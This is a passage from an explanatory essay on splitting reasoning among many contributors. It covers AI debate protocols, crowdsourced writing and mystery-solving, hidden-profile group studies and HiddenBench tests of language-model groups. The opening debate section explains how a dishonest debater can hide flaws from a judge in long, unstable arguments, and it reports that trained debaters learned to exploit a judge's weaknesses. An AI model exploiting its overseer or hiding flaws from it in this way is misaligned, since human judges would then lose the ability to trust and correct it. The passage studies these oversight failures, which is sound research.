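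Take the 100 ranges again, in a simplified game with one round. Bob says that exactly one of the claims is false and gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks a claim and says that 99 per cent is too low. If the claim is true, Bob was off by 0.01, and she gains that much. If it is false, she loses 0.99. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is either, her average result is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

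Alice gets the same average by saying "too high", so Bob can admit that he does not know where the mistake is without losing anything. In the full game, Alice can also gain by catching Bob in an inconsistency, such as doubting the main claim while giving its parts probabilities that make it nearly certain.

But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose all 100 steps are true and Alice knows it. Bob again says that one of them is false and he can't tell which. His verdict on the conclusion is completely wrong, yet his estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point. Alice picks a step, shows that it is true, and gains 0.01.

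To rule this out, the proof requires Alice's argument to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

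Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of whether most studies of a drug show that it works. Say that 40 out of 60 studies do. To lose the majority, at least 10 of those 40 would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of them, and this makes ρ equal to 4. The chain of 100 steps, where one error is enough, has a ρ of 100:

| Argument | Chance that any one piece is wrong | Worst-case chance that the conclusion is wrong |
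|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies favour the drug | 1% | 4% |
| 100 steps, all of them necessary | 1% | 100% |

If an argument is stable, Bob cannot be badly wrong about its conclusion while staying nearly right about every part. The rewards also grow each round, so when his figures are finally checked against the truth, Alice gains more than she could have lost in earlier rounds.

If Alice is dishonest, the theorem protects the judge whether or not her argument is stable. If she is honest but has only an unstable argument, she loses, even though she is right and may be able to answer every question about it. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those parts of an argument instead.

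The method can save a lot of work where it applies. In a game with five rounds and ten subclaims per round, random checking needs on the order of 10⁵ = 100,000 debates to expose a single hidden flaw. If ρ is 4, the figure is 4⁵, or about a thousand. However, the bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in theory it is better to split an argument into few parts at a time.

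The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting his figures against the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find a strategy that is as good. The main theorem in the first version was wrong because the definition of stability was faulty. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

### Whether stable arguments are common

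*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which explains the idea for a wider audience, suggests that one can always construct a stable argument for a claim if enough independent pieces of evidence support it. But somebody has to know that the pieces are independent. Ten newspaper reports of an event are not independent evidence if they all rely on the same news agency. A judge who sees each report alone cannot notice this, and it is uncertain how well people can judge independence even when they see all the evidence.

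In the discussion that followed, Barnes praised the technical work but called the paper's title a bit misleading. She did not think the new rules solved the examples from 2020, since an argument is not stable if its errors add up or if every step has to be right. She saw two remaining hopes. One was that most things people or machines know have a compact, stable argument, and her debaters had not looked hard enough for one. The other was that someone could design a game that detects when debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one, which would make it safe to trust a long, delicate argument from someone who understands it well.

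Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the method assumes two players with the same knowledge and abilities, which is easy to arrange with two copies of one language model. This assumption is a serious restriction with people, because two physicists have different training, and a dishonest one could build the argument around a subject the other has never studied.

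### Later tests

In *When Debate Fails*, Harvard students Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play the game. The questions were about passages several thousand words long, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The model playing Bob did badly, with accuracy staying around 0.6. In a sample debate, it gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50 per cent even though it had the passage. The model playing Alice often gave subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and its play hardly changed with training.

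Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, but they list the small models and shallow trees as limitations. They also did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the theory, though it suggests that a player must be fairly good at splitting a claim before any scoring rule can help.

Stronger models have done better in ordinary debates. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In another set of model experiments, *debate with self play best of n optimization*, debaters sometimes learned to exploit a particular judge's weaknesses, and additional rounds of debate reduced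 the problem. That result is only slightly relevant to Ought's unanswered question about deeper trees, because extra rounds let debaters say more, whereas Ought's extra levels divided an argument among judges who could not see each other's part.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, cites a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which debate was effective with strong human debaters, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. However, judges in debates usually read the whole exchange, so results like these are weak evidence about people who see only one step.

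In the 2025 discussion with Barnes, Irving said that the experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped to see more work with human participants. Barnes wanted such experiments to use well-informed, well-trained judges who study each case closely, and to test whether the judges get the right answer almost every time. She argued that researchers who only want to show a statistically significant improvement need many cases, so they have to limit the effort spent on each one and examine it only superficially.

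## Crowd workers who write reports and solve mysteries from fragments

Most of the people in Ought's experiments knew what the research was for, and Barnes and Christiano tested their judges before accepting them. Requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, instead hire strangers for a few minutes and may never work with them again. These *crowd workers* do well at jobs like labelling photographs, where they can label each photograph without knowing about the others. In the 2010s, several research groups tried to get crowds to do work whose pieces have to fit together, such as writing an article or solving a crime.

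### An article without an editor in charge

The Knowledge Accelerator, built at Carnegie Mellon University with the engineering company Bosch, takes a question and produces an article that answers it. Earlier systems relied on a few people to keep track of the whole. In *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), Hahn, Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether software could instead assemble the whole from small contributions by people who each saw only part of it.

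The first workers looked for sources and picked out useful information. A program called Alloy then sorted this material by topic, combining people's judgements with machine learning. Other workers turned the sorted material into text and edited it. One of the questions was how to unclog a bathroom drain. Someone collecting material for it needs only the question and a web page, and someone writing about plungers needs only what the pages say about plungers.

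*Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016) reports that the system wrote articles on 11 questions, including how to fix a PlayStation 3 that shows a solid yellow light and which day trips from Barcelona are best. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, except for travel sites. The comparison pages included the top five Google results and some pages by well-known experts. Aniket Kittur, who led the work, thought the travel pages were probably good because travel is big business on the internet. A list of the best trips may also be harder to assemble from fragments, since somebody has to weigh each trip against the others, whereas a method for clearing a drain can be described by itself.

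An article cost about $100, enough to pay one person the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour for almost fourteen hours. The articles were compared with existing web pages, not with what one person could have written in that time, and they had an advantage over any single page because they drew on many. The result is good evidence that a crowd can write a useful article this way, but little evidence about how much was lost by splitting the work.

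Kittur said the price might fall substantially if the system delivered a list instead of a coherent article. Much of the money apparently went toward making the pieces read as one text.

### Where the overview went

The university's announcement that only the computer had seen the big picture is partly right. In an ordinary crowd project, a supervisor fixes the outline at the start, often without knowing much about the subject. CrowdForge, an earlier system by Kittur, Smus and colleagues (2011), had workers write the outline before collecting facts for it. The Knowledge Accelerator instead derived its outline from the material. If many pages recommended a plunger, the passages about plungers would form a group, so no one had to know beforehand that plungers mattered.

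But the designers had decided that workers would collect material, then sort it, then write, and had chosen what to ask at each stage. The designers thus supplied the knowledge of how to write an informative article. Unlike de Prony's planners, who had to understand logarithms, they needed to know nothing about drains or Barcelona, so they could use one workflow for all 11 questions. This advantage requires the answers to fall into sections, and the sections to be largely independent of each other.

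Suppose different workers write the sections of a guide to unclogging drains, and one section recommends a plunger while another recommends a chemical cleaner. Both may be sound, but a reader who tries the cleaner first and then the plunger may splash caustic liquid in their face. A worker who has seen only one of the sections has no reason to warn against this.

The MicroWriter, a similar system that Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh (2016) describe in *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks*, builds an outline from the work of people who look at one item at a time. It starts by collecting ideas of a sentence or two. Users then see one idea at a time and label it. Next they see one label beside a list of the others and merge those that mean the same, so that "cost" and "budget" become one. After a last check of which labels fit each idea, the software takes the label with the fewest ideas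 and has someone write a paragraph from them. It removes those ideas from the pool and repeats until none are left. Finally it orders the paragraphs, with the most popular labels first.

Nineteen people in six groups of co-workers tried the software on reports about their own projects. They produced many ideas quickly, but still had to coordinate on anything that needed discussion. Teevan and colleagues also observed that someone had to rearrange the paragraphs and smooth the text afterwards, outside the system. These writers all knew their projects, so they should have had less trouble than strangers would. The software also locks the outline once writing begins, because changing it would make finished paragraphs useless. If a writer discovers in the last stage that two topics belong together, it is too late to change the outline.

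### Five steps to a culprit

An article can survive a weak section. A mystery usually has one right answer, and a single overlooked fact can hide it. Li, Luther and North (2018), in *CrowdIA*, divided the solving of mysteries into five steps, taken from a model of how intelligence analysts work. Each crowd worker did one small task in one step:

| Step | What a worker saw | What the worker did | How the software combined the answers |
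|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | Up to 600 words of documents that mention the same people or places | Rated how relevant each document was | Majority vote |
| 2. Extract | Two relevant documents | Wrote down who did what, where and when | The next worker corrected the list |
| 3. Organise | Some of these facts | Named a possible suspect or target and tagged the evidence | Majority vote |
| 4. Compare | The evidence on two candidates | Picked the likelier one | Majority vote, with the winner going on to the next round |
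| 5. Write | The evidence on the winner | Wrote the conclusion | The next worker revised it |

The workers knew the question because the instructions for every task began with what was known about the case. They lacked most of the evidence but could tell what it was for.

| Mystery | Documents | Workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trampled Mr Potter's flowers? | 3 | 5 | Solved |
| Who killed Mr Boddy? | 9 | 76 | Solved |
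| Where will the terrorists set off their bomb? | 13 | 135 | Right answer lost the final by one vote |

Solving two out of three mysteries is less impressive than it sounds, because the first was hardly split at all. It was 227 words long, and five workers each did one step in turn. Together they spent about 52 minutes on a text that takes one minute to read. The murder mystery is the better test. There was some evidence against every suspect, but only Miss Scarlet had the weapon, the motive and the opportunity, and these facts were in separate documents. The crowd combined them correctly.

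Here too the designers had supplied part of the thinking. In the murder case, workers in the third step chose from three tags, "means", "motive" and "opportunity". Anyone who sorts evidence under those headings is using a theory of how to convict a murderer, whether they know it or not. In an earlier trial, workers had drawn their own diagrams of how the facts were connected. The next workers had great difficulty understanding these diagrams, and the ready-made tags were much easier to pass on.

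There was no such theory for the bomb plot, so the tags were the known facts about the attack, on the assumption that the target would be the place with the most suspicious activity. The target was the New York Stock Exchange, but the crowd chose North Bergen, New Jersey, where the terrorists had kept the explosive in a carpet shop. A hiding place also attracts suspicious activity, so the assumption was a poor way to tell it from a target.

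Li and colleagues trace the mistake to the second step. One document showed that a terrorist worked at the target, but nobody wrote this down, so workers compared the stock exchange with North Bergen without the best evidence for the stock exchange. One of them preferred New Jersey because the police had found explosive there, which was reasonable given what that worker could see.

A run of one of the two harder mysteries cost about $50. On the bomb plot, the average times for the five steps add up to nearly 29 hours. Many workers must have taken breaks, since tagging took 12 minutes on average but half the workers needed only about 3. The researchers had based the pay on estimates that add up to roughly four and a half hours. One person could read the reports in about ten minutes, but would need much longer to solve the case. Li and colleagues left a comparison with a single person to future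 work, so the overhead of splitting the work is unknown.

### Facts that drop out for good

A year later, in *Dropping the Baton*, Li, Manns and colleagues (2019) used the same plot, with changed names and longer documents, to find out where the errors came from. They hired 325 workers. In one version, every step started from correct material the researchers had prepared. In the others, each step started from what the previous workers had produced.

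When given correct material, workers in the last step wrote complete accounts that connected all six key facts, but the account written from the crowd's own material contained only one. This was partly due to carelessness, but good workers could also fail because of what earlier workers had passed on. In the second step, a worker wrote that a terrorist named Whappadder was going to pick up a carpet, when he actually owned the carpet shop and the "carpet" was the explosive. Nobody corrected this, and four of the five versions of the final account written from this material repeated it.

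Experienced analysts often check the original documents before relying on a colleague's summary. Most of the crowd workers accepted what they received as correct. They had little choice, because workers in later steps saw the extracted facts but not the documents.

Wrongly including material did less harm than leaving it out. If the first workers let through an irrelevant document, later workers often saw that it had no connection with the known facts and dropped it. But they could not recover a missing fact. When each worker in the first step saw one document, workers rejected the one about the stock exchange, so the right answer was not among the final candidates. When each worker saw more documents, they kept that one, but nobody extracted the facts about the stock exchange from it. None of the versions that relied on the crowd's own material found the target.

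This suggests that early steps should let through too much rather than too little, and Li and colleagues recommend something close to that for the later handovers. But every extra document makes more work for everyone after it, and with enough decoys, the later workers would have as much to sort through as the first ones did.

### How much of the whole to show

Two of the relevant documents mentioned terrorists only by false names, and another document explained who they were. A worker who saw either of the first two by itself could not tell that it mattered. This is the connection problem that made Ought's question trees so large. Fifteen documents form 105 pairs, and splitting them into five groups of three brings together only 15 of those pairs. The software grouped documents that mentioned the same names or places, as a guess at which pairs mattered.

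The follow-up study compared three sizes of group:

| Documents per worker in step 1 | Relevant documents found, out of 10 | Irrelevant documents kept, out of 5 | Facts extracted in step 2 | Place chosen as the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | A flat in Queens, New York |
| 3 | 9 | 1 or 3 | 12 | New York State |
| All 15 | 10 | 4 | 7 | Springfield, Virginia |

(Li and colleagues give both figures for the irrelevant documents in the middle row.) Seeing more helped people find connections, including false ones. One worker linked a Dutch passport to a phone call from the Netherlands, though the two belonged to different crimes. In the second step, workers who were given everything extracted the least and completely ignored five of the relevant documents. Their task was about 6,000 words long, and they had expected a few minutes' work.

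Seeing more did help workers compare candidates, though. Those who saw all the candidates together could rule some out and gave more careful reasons, even though their answer was further from the truth. Reading a document closely and weighing several possibilities seem to require different amounts of context. The evidence for this is thin, because there was only one run for each size, and only three people did the first step in the version with all 15 documents.

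*Crowdlines* (Luther, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) found a clearer benefit from showing workers more context. They combined several web sources on an unfamiliar subject into one outline. Their work was faster and better when the screen showed more of the surrounding material and imposed less structure. In a second experiment, workers who merged material in parallel, in tournament-style rounds, were faster and produced better and more varied outlines than workers who took turns improving a single one. Outlining is closer to comparing candidates than to extracting facts, so the benefit of seeing more fits the pattern in the mystery.

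Another method is to give people a short version of the whole. In *Context Trees* (2014), Vasilis Verroios and Michael Bernstein had workers summarise neighbouring parts of a story, then had others summarise the summaries, until one text covered everything. The summaries then went back down the tree to people who judged how important each scene was. For a 4,000-word story and a 100-minute film, their ratings were nearly as accurate as those of people who had seen the whole work, and much better than those of people who had seen only separate pieces.

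This result is attractive because no one in the tree has to read everything, yet everyone gets some idea of the plot. But a summary keeps what seems important to its writer, which suits a question about importance. Summaries would probably have failed in the bomb investigation, where a false name in a routine report seems unimportant until someone has read the other report.

### Plans that cannot turn back

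Before building their system, Li, Luther and North asked individuals to work through the five steps alone. Everyone who tried the difficult mystery had to go back and change earlier work, usually by adding documents and facts they had passed over. Once they had a theory, they could see what they had missed. The crowd could not revise earlier steps because its work moved only forward. The researchers designed a way for an expert to mark a problem and send it back to the step where it arose, but they did not test it.

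Bernstein, with Daniela Retelny and Melissa Valentine, argued in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017) that this is a basic limit of splitting work in advance. They studied 22 workers in six teams that developed websites according to fixed workflows. The workflows helped coordinate people, but often stopped them from changing the plan when the job did not go as the planners had expected. The researchers argued that complex work always departs from expectations sooner or later, so better planning would not remove the problem.

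Fixed plans can save time when they suit the task. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues organised paid experts into a sequence of linked tasks, and these teams needed about half the working time of teams that managed themselves. But when some of the same researchers later tried this approach on more open-ended goals, the teams kept failing. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues explain that such goals can't be completely divided beforehand. The steps for mocking up a screen can be known in advance, but nobody can list the steps for an invention before knowing what it will be.

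Some remedies would keep the workflow. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021), a page of study notes on this research, lists a panic button for workers who think a task is badly designed, the right to send work back to an earlier stage, and managers who deal with both. Workers would also learn how the whole workflow is organized. A panic button would help with faults that workers can see in their own tasks, such as an instruction that makes no sense. It would have been little use to the person who rejected the stock exchange document, who had no idea that anything was wrong.

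Valentine and colleagues went further by letting teams change the plan as they worked. Any member could copy the plan, change the tasks or who reported to whom, and submit it to the person above them. If that person agreed, the software updated the plan and hired any extra people, in about 14 minutes on average. Three outside leaders each got a budget and six weeks. One wanted an app for ambulance crews to report injuries to a hospital, another a storytelling card game, and the third a website for planning workshops. All three finished, and independent experts judged the products to be of acceptable quality.

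The 93 workers spent 3,261 hours on 639 tasks, at a total cost of about $89,000. They changed the plan 566 times. When ambulance workers tried a first version of the app, it did not suit the most serious injuries, so the team leads added 15 tasks to redesign it. The card game's leaders had hired twelve poets to write verses for the cards. Each verse was fine on its own, but somebody had to read them together to notice that they did not sound alike. The leaders then hired another poet to go through them all.

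These teams are evidence that complex work benefits from a changeable plan, but without a comparison group, the size of the benefit is unknown. Some members complained that constant change had replaced careful planning. The teams also gave up much of what makes factored cognition interesting, because new members were introduced to the project's purpose and to the tasks before and after their own, and everybody could see the timeline and talk in a shared chat.

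Even so, the people with the narrowest view rarely changed the plan. In the paper's text, ordinary workers account for 22.4 per cent of the changes and leaders for 9.4 per cent, but the paper's figures for the three projects add up to the reverse. On those figures, workers without a team to lead proposed about 53 of the 566 changes. They proposed none in the ambulance project, which had more changes than the other two combined.

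## Groups whose members each hold part of the evidence

The crowd workers in the mystery experiments could not talk to each other, so the person who rejected the document about the stock exchange could not ask whether anyone else could use it. An obvious remedy is to let people discuss what they know. Psychologists have tested this since 1985 with the *hidden profile*, a task in which group members have different facts. Each member's own facts favour the wrong choice, but all the facts together favour the right one.

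### Seven facts against four

Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates, Anna and Ben. Seven facts speak for Anna and four for Ben, and all of them are equally important. Everyone knows all four facts about Ben but only one of the facts about Anna. Each person also knows two more facts about Anna that the others don't:

| | Facts for Anna | Facts for Ben | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
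| Member 1 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | Ben, 4 to 3 |
| Member 2 | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | Ben, 4 to 3 |
| Member 3 | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | Ben, 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | Anna, 7 to 4 |

The numbers come from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which started this line of research.

Voting does not help, because all three would vote for Ben. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a smaller example of this, in which three people decide whether a suspect is guilty. All of them know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person leans towards guilty by two facts to one, although the group as a whole has three exonerating facts. Combining votes works when people make different mistakes, but here they all make the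 same one for the same reason.

A little discussion ought to help. If each member mentions one private fact about Anna, everyone hears two new ones and then knows five facts in favor of Anna and four in favor of Ben.

### An election for student president

In the experiment, students at Miami University in Ohio met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad ones and four neutral ones. B and C each had four good points, four bad ones and eight neutral ones.

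In 18 groups, everyone read the complete profiles. In the other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of its good ones. In some of these groups, every member's sheet made B look best. In the rest, two members' sheets favoured B and two favoured C. Each group's four sheets together always contained all the information in the complete profiles.

Of the groups with complete profiles, 83 per cent chose A, compared with only 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information that reached a decision. Where all the sheets favoured B, discussion strengthened the mistaken preference for B, raising the share of members who held it from 61 to 75 per cent. Each of the seven groups with divided information that chose A included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

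Stasser and Titus expected the groups split between B and C to do better, because people who disagree have a reason to compare what they know. Those groups did no better, and if anything chose A less often (12 per cent against 24), though the difference could be chance.

The instructions told the students that their descriptions could be incomplete and that other members might have information they lacked.

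"Best" here only means that A had the most points that other students had rated as desirable and important, so a sensible person could prefer B. But the groups with complete profiles had the same facts and mostly chose A, so differences in taste don't explain the result.

### What sixty-five studies found

In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies in a meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, they found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members each had all the information.

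That figure could refer to chances or to odds, and the two readings give very different results. If fully informed groups are right 80 per cent of the time, an eighth of that chance is 10 per cent. But their odds of being right are 4 to 1, and an eighth of those odds is 1 to 2, which is a chance of 33 per cent. Meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes usually compare odds, so 33 per cent is probably closer to the intended meaning.

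Groups make better decisions when they discuss facts that only one member has. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Adding people helps less reliably. Larger groups tend to talk longer and spend a larger share of the discussion on what everyone already knows. Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, studied online discussions of up to 32 people and found that participants in medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

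Groups can also appoint somebody to argue against the option most members favour. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that only talked. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that a devil's advocate helps less when the facts are more misleading.

### Why private facts stay private

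Part of the problem is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each of the three people choosing between Anna and Ben has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one of them knows then has a 30 per cent chance of coming up. If all three know it, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. In a group of six, the chance rises to 88 per cent for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30 per cent for a fact only one person knows.

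People also arrive with a preference and tend to argue for it. Suppose that the members, who all start out favouring Ben, are only half as likely to mention a fact about Anna:

| | Facts for Anna | Facts for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the group | 7 | 4 |
| Mentioned on average, if members are neutral | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mentioned on average, if members favour Ben | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Anna's large lead disappears in the second row, and Ben is well ahead in the third. The 30 per cent figure is invented, but Stasser and Titus predicted this pattern. The students in their study wrote down what they remembered before and after the discussion. In the groups with divided information, students remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, which most of them had read beforehand. They learned little about the winner's bad points, although the other members could have told them.

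*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* adds that groups repeat shared arguments more often, and that people fail to correct for the repetition. The same argument can seem stronger when three members have each made it once than when only one member has.

An early preference can lead people to a poor choice even after all the facts have been shared. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants part of the information about a hiring decision, then had them read the record of a discussion in which the members exchanged all their facts. The participants had no colleagues to persuade or agree with, yet they hardly ever found the best candidate. They seem to have judged the new facts by their fit with the choice they had already made.

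A group could overcome some of this by, for example, having each person read out their whole sheet before anyone states an opinion. That is practical with sixteen facts about each candidate. In most real decisions, people know far too much to recite, so they have to choose what to mention, and they can only choose well if they know what the others know.

An evacuation task shows the difficulty. It comes from Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (this is Yuxuan Li, not the Li of the mystery experiments). Four village leaders have to choose between West City, which lies across a bridge, East Town, which lies beyond a tunnel, and North Hill. They all know that a mudslide has covered the footpaths to North Hill, which makes it look like the worst choice. Each leader also knows one thing that the others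 don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has stopped the supply truck.

Together, the facts about the river and the dam mean that the bridge is about to flood. The facts about the truck and the fire mean that the tunnel is blocked. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway.

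The leader who knows about the river may well think the bridge is fine for now and see no reason to mention the river level, because they would have to know about the dam to recognise that it matters. In the choice between Anna and Ben, a member could at least see that a private fact favoured Anna. Here, people have to decide what to say before they have heard the information that would show them what is relevant.

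The leaders could share everything they knew if each had only one private fact. With a hundred each, there would be 60,000 pairs of facts held by different people, and only two of those pairs would settle the question. Talking then helps only if someone asks the right question or happens to mention the right fact.

### Thirty-eight people colour a network

Groups can do very well with partial views when each member knows which information matters. In *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*, Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006) recruited 55 students, 38 of whom played at a time. Each player controlled one point in a network and had to give it a different colour from all the points linked to it. Assigning rooms to events is a similar problem, in which the points are events, the links join events that overlap in time, and the colours are rooms.

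The players had only as many colours as the network needed. They could change colour at any time but could not talk, and most saw only their own colour and those of their neighbours. A bar on the screen roughly showed the whole group's progress. In each game, the group had five minutes and a player could earn $5.

The groups solved 31 of 38 games, half of these within 44 seconds. Four of the six networks were rings, three of them with extra links. The other two grew by a rule that gives new links mostly to points that already have many, which produces a few highly connected hubs:

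| Network | Colours | Average steps between two players | Games solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ring | 2 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 seconds |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 seconds |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 seconds |
| Ring with two leaders | 2 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 seconds |
| Hubs, fewer links | 3 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 seconds |
| Hubs, more links | 4 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 seconds |

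(The averages count an unsolved game as 300 seconds.) Extra links on a ring make each person's task harder, because each person has to differ from more neighbours with still only two colours to choose from. But the extra links make the group faster, probably because a clash has fewer steps to travel before somebody can resolve it.

How hard a network is also depends on what people do with their limited view. Kearns and colleagues compared the players with a simple computer procedure that picks a point with a clash and gives it an unused colour, or a random one if none is unused. The procedure needed an average of 378 colour changes on the plain ring and 8,797 on the ring with two leaders, even though the latter was the easiest network for people. The players used subtler methods. They deliberately introduced a clash on 181 occasions, and many said they did this when the group seemed stuck.

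Like the students choosing a president, the colouring players did not see the whole problem. But the screen showed each player every dependence that concerned them as a line, and a clash was visible to both of the people who could fix it. The colouring is right if every linked pair is right, so the players could divide the checking as easily as the work. By contrast, nothing marks the connection between the river and the dam, and four leaders who all agree on the wrong town see no clash.

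The researchers also varied how much the players could see. Some saw how many links each neighbour had, and in a minority of games everyone saw the whole network. On the rings, a wider view made groups faster. A ring can be correctly coloured with two colours in only two ways, and groups with a narrow view often wavered between them, while groups that saw the whole network quickly settled on one.

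On the networks with hubs, groups did worse when players saw more of the network. They solved all four games when players saw only their neighbours' colours, two of four when players also saw how many links each neighbour had, and none of four when players saw the whole network. Kearns and colleagues suggest that the players had too much to take in, or that watching distant parts of the network distracted them from their own. Four games per view is very little evidence, and the way the screen displayed the network may also have mattered.

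In *From “In” to “Over”*, people who worked alone and could see the whole network did impressively well on three kinds of network problem. These were not the same games, but the result suggests that one person can handle a full view. The view may be much harder to use while 37 other people keep changing what it shows.

### Language models with the same missing facts

The evacuation task belongs to HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks that Li and colleagues built for language models. They wrote three tasks and adapted five from studies with people. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote 200 more, and the researchers kept the 57 that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one member's share. Each model in a group received the shared facts and a private one, and did not learn that the others had different information.

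With divided facts, 15 models were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion. Single models that had all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave three of the tasks to 96 people, who chatted online in groups of four for 15 minutes:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
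| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

The same failure does appear. Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and about a third of it for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 15 models. How much discussion helped a model had little to do with how well it reasoned when it had all the evidence. In groups, versions of GPT-5 did hardly better than some smaller models. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

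Longer discussions and larger groups did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 was right 23.3 per cent of the time after 15 rounds of discussion and 13.3 per cent after 20. Discussion raised its accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though most group sizes had only a handful of tasks.

Several other changes to the discussion show where it goes wrong:

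| Change to GPT-4.1's discussion | Tasks | Usual accuracy | Accuracy with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that members have different facts | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| An instruction to share all information | 3 | 23% | 47% |
| One member who argues against the others | 3 | 23% | 49% |
| A member who summarises every round | 18 | 4% | 24% |
| Two rounds of facts and doubts before deciding | 18 | 4% | 80% |
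| Software adds each member's facts to its first message | 18 | 4% | 93% |

The last row shows that GPT-4.1 can combine the facts once it has them. Its groups mostly fail because members do not mention the facts they hold. Weaker models tended to agree on a town before members had shared their private facts, while the best models noticed when a point was new to them and asked for more.

This differs somewhat from the results with people. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's readers saw a complete exchange of the facts and still chose wrongly. The models may be less likely to keep their first choice, but the tasks also differ. In the evacuation task, the pooled facts rule out two of the three towns, whereas people judging job applicants can still defend the choice they have already made.

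Adding a dissenting member does not always help groups of models either. One dissenter roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 per cent on the same three tasks. Gemini had already been sharing its facts well without help, and the dissenter apparently interfered with this.

In the version with two rounds of facts and doubts, each member gives one or two relevant facts and one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Everyone then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. This method also raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller version to more than 70 per cent. It works even if nobody tells the models that their facts differ, and a committee of people could easily adopt it.

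Later researchers have tried to get models to think about what the others know. *BASIS* (2026) describes a HiddenBench test in which each model has to consider what the other members may know or lack, then use this to ask a question, supply missing evidence or revise its choice. *Consilience* (2026) instead looks for better ways to control the communication, on the grounds that more members and more rounds do not guarantee better reasoning.

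Requiring members to disclose everything works so well in HiddenBench partly because each member's share fits into one message. In the bomb investigation, by contrast, the crowd workers who received every document overlooked much of the relevant material.

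## Mathematical proofs whose contributors know only their part

Mathematicians can accept work from strangers who know only one part of a problem, because a proof needs every step and a computer program can now find a missing one. A committee, by contrast, usually cannot tell when it has overlooked a fact.

### Twenty-two million questions about equations

In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, partly to test how large numbers of people could do research together online. The project concerns operations, written ◇, that turn two things into one, as addition turns 2 and 3 into 5. An equational law is an equation that must hold for all values of its letters. For example, the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, holds for addition but not for subtraction.

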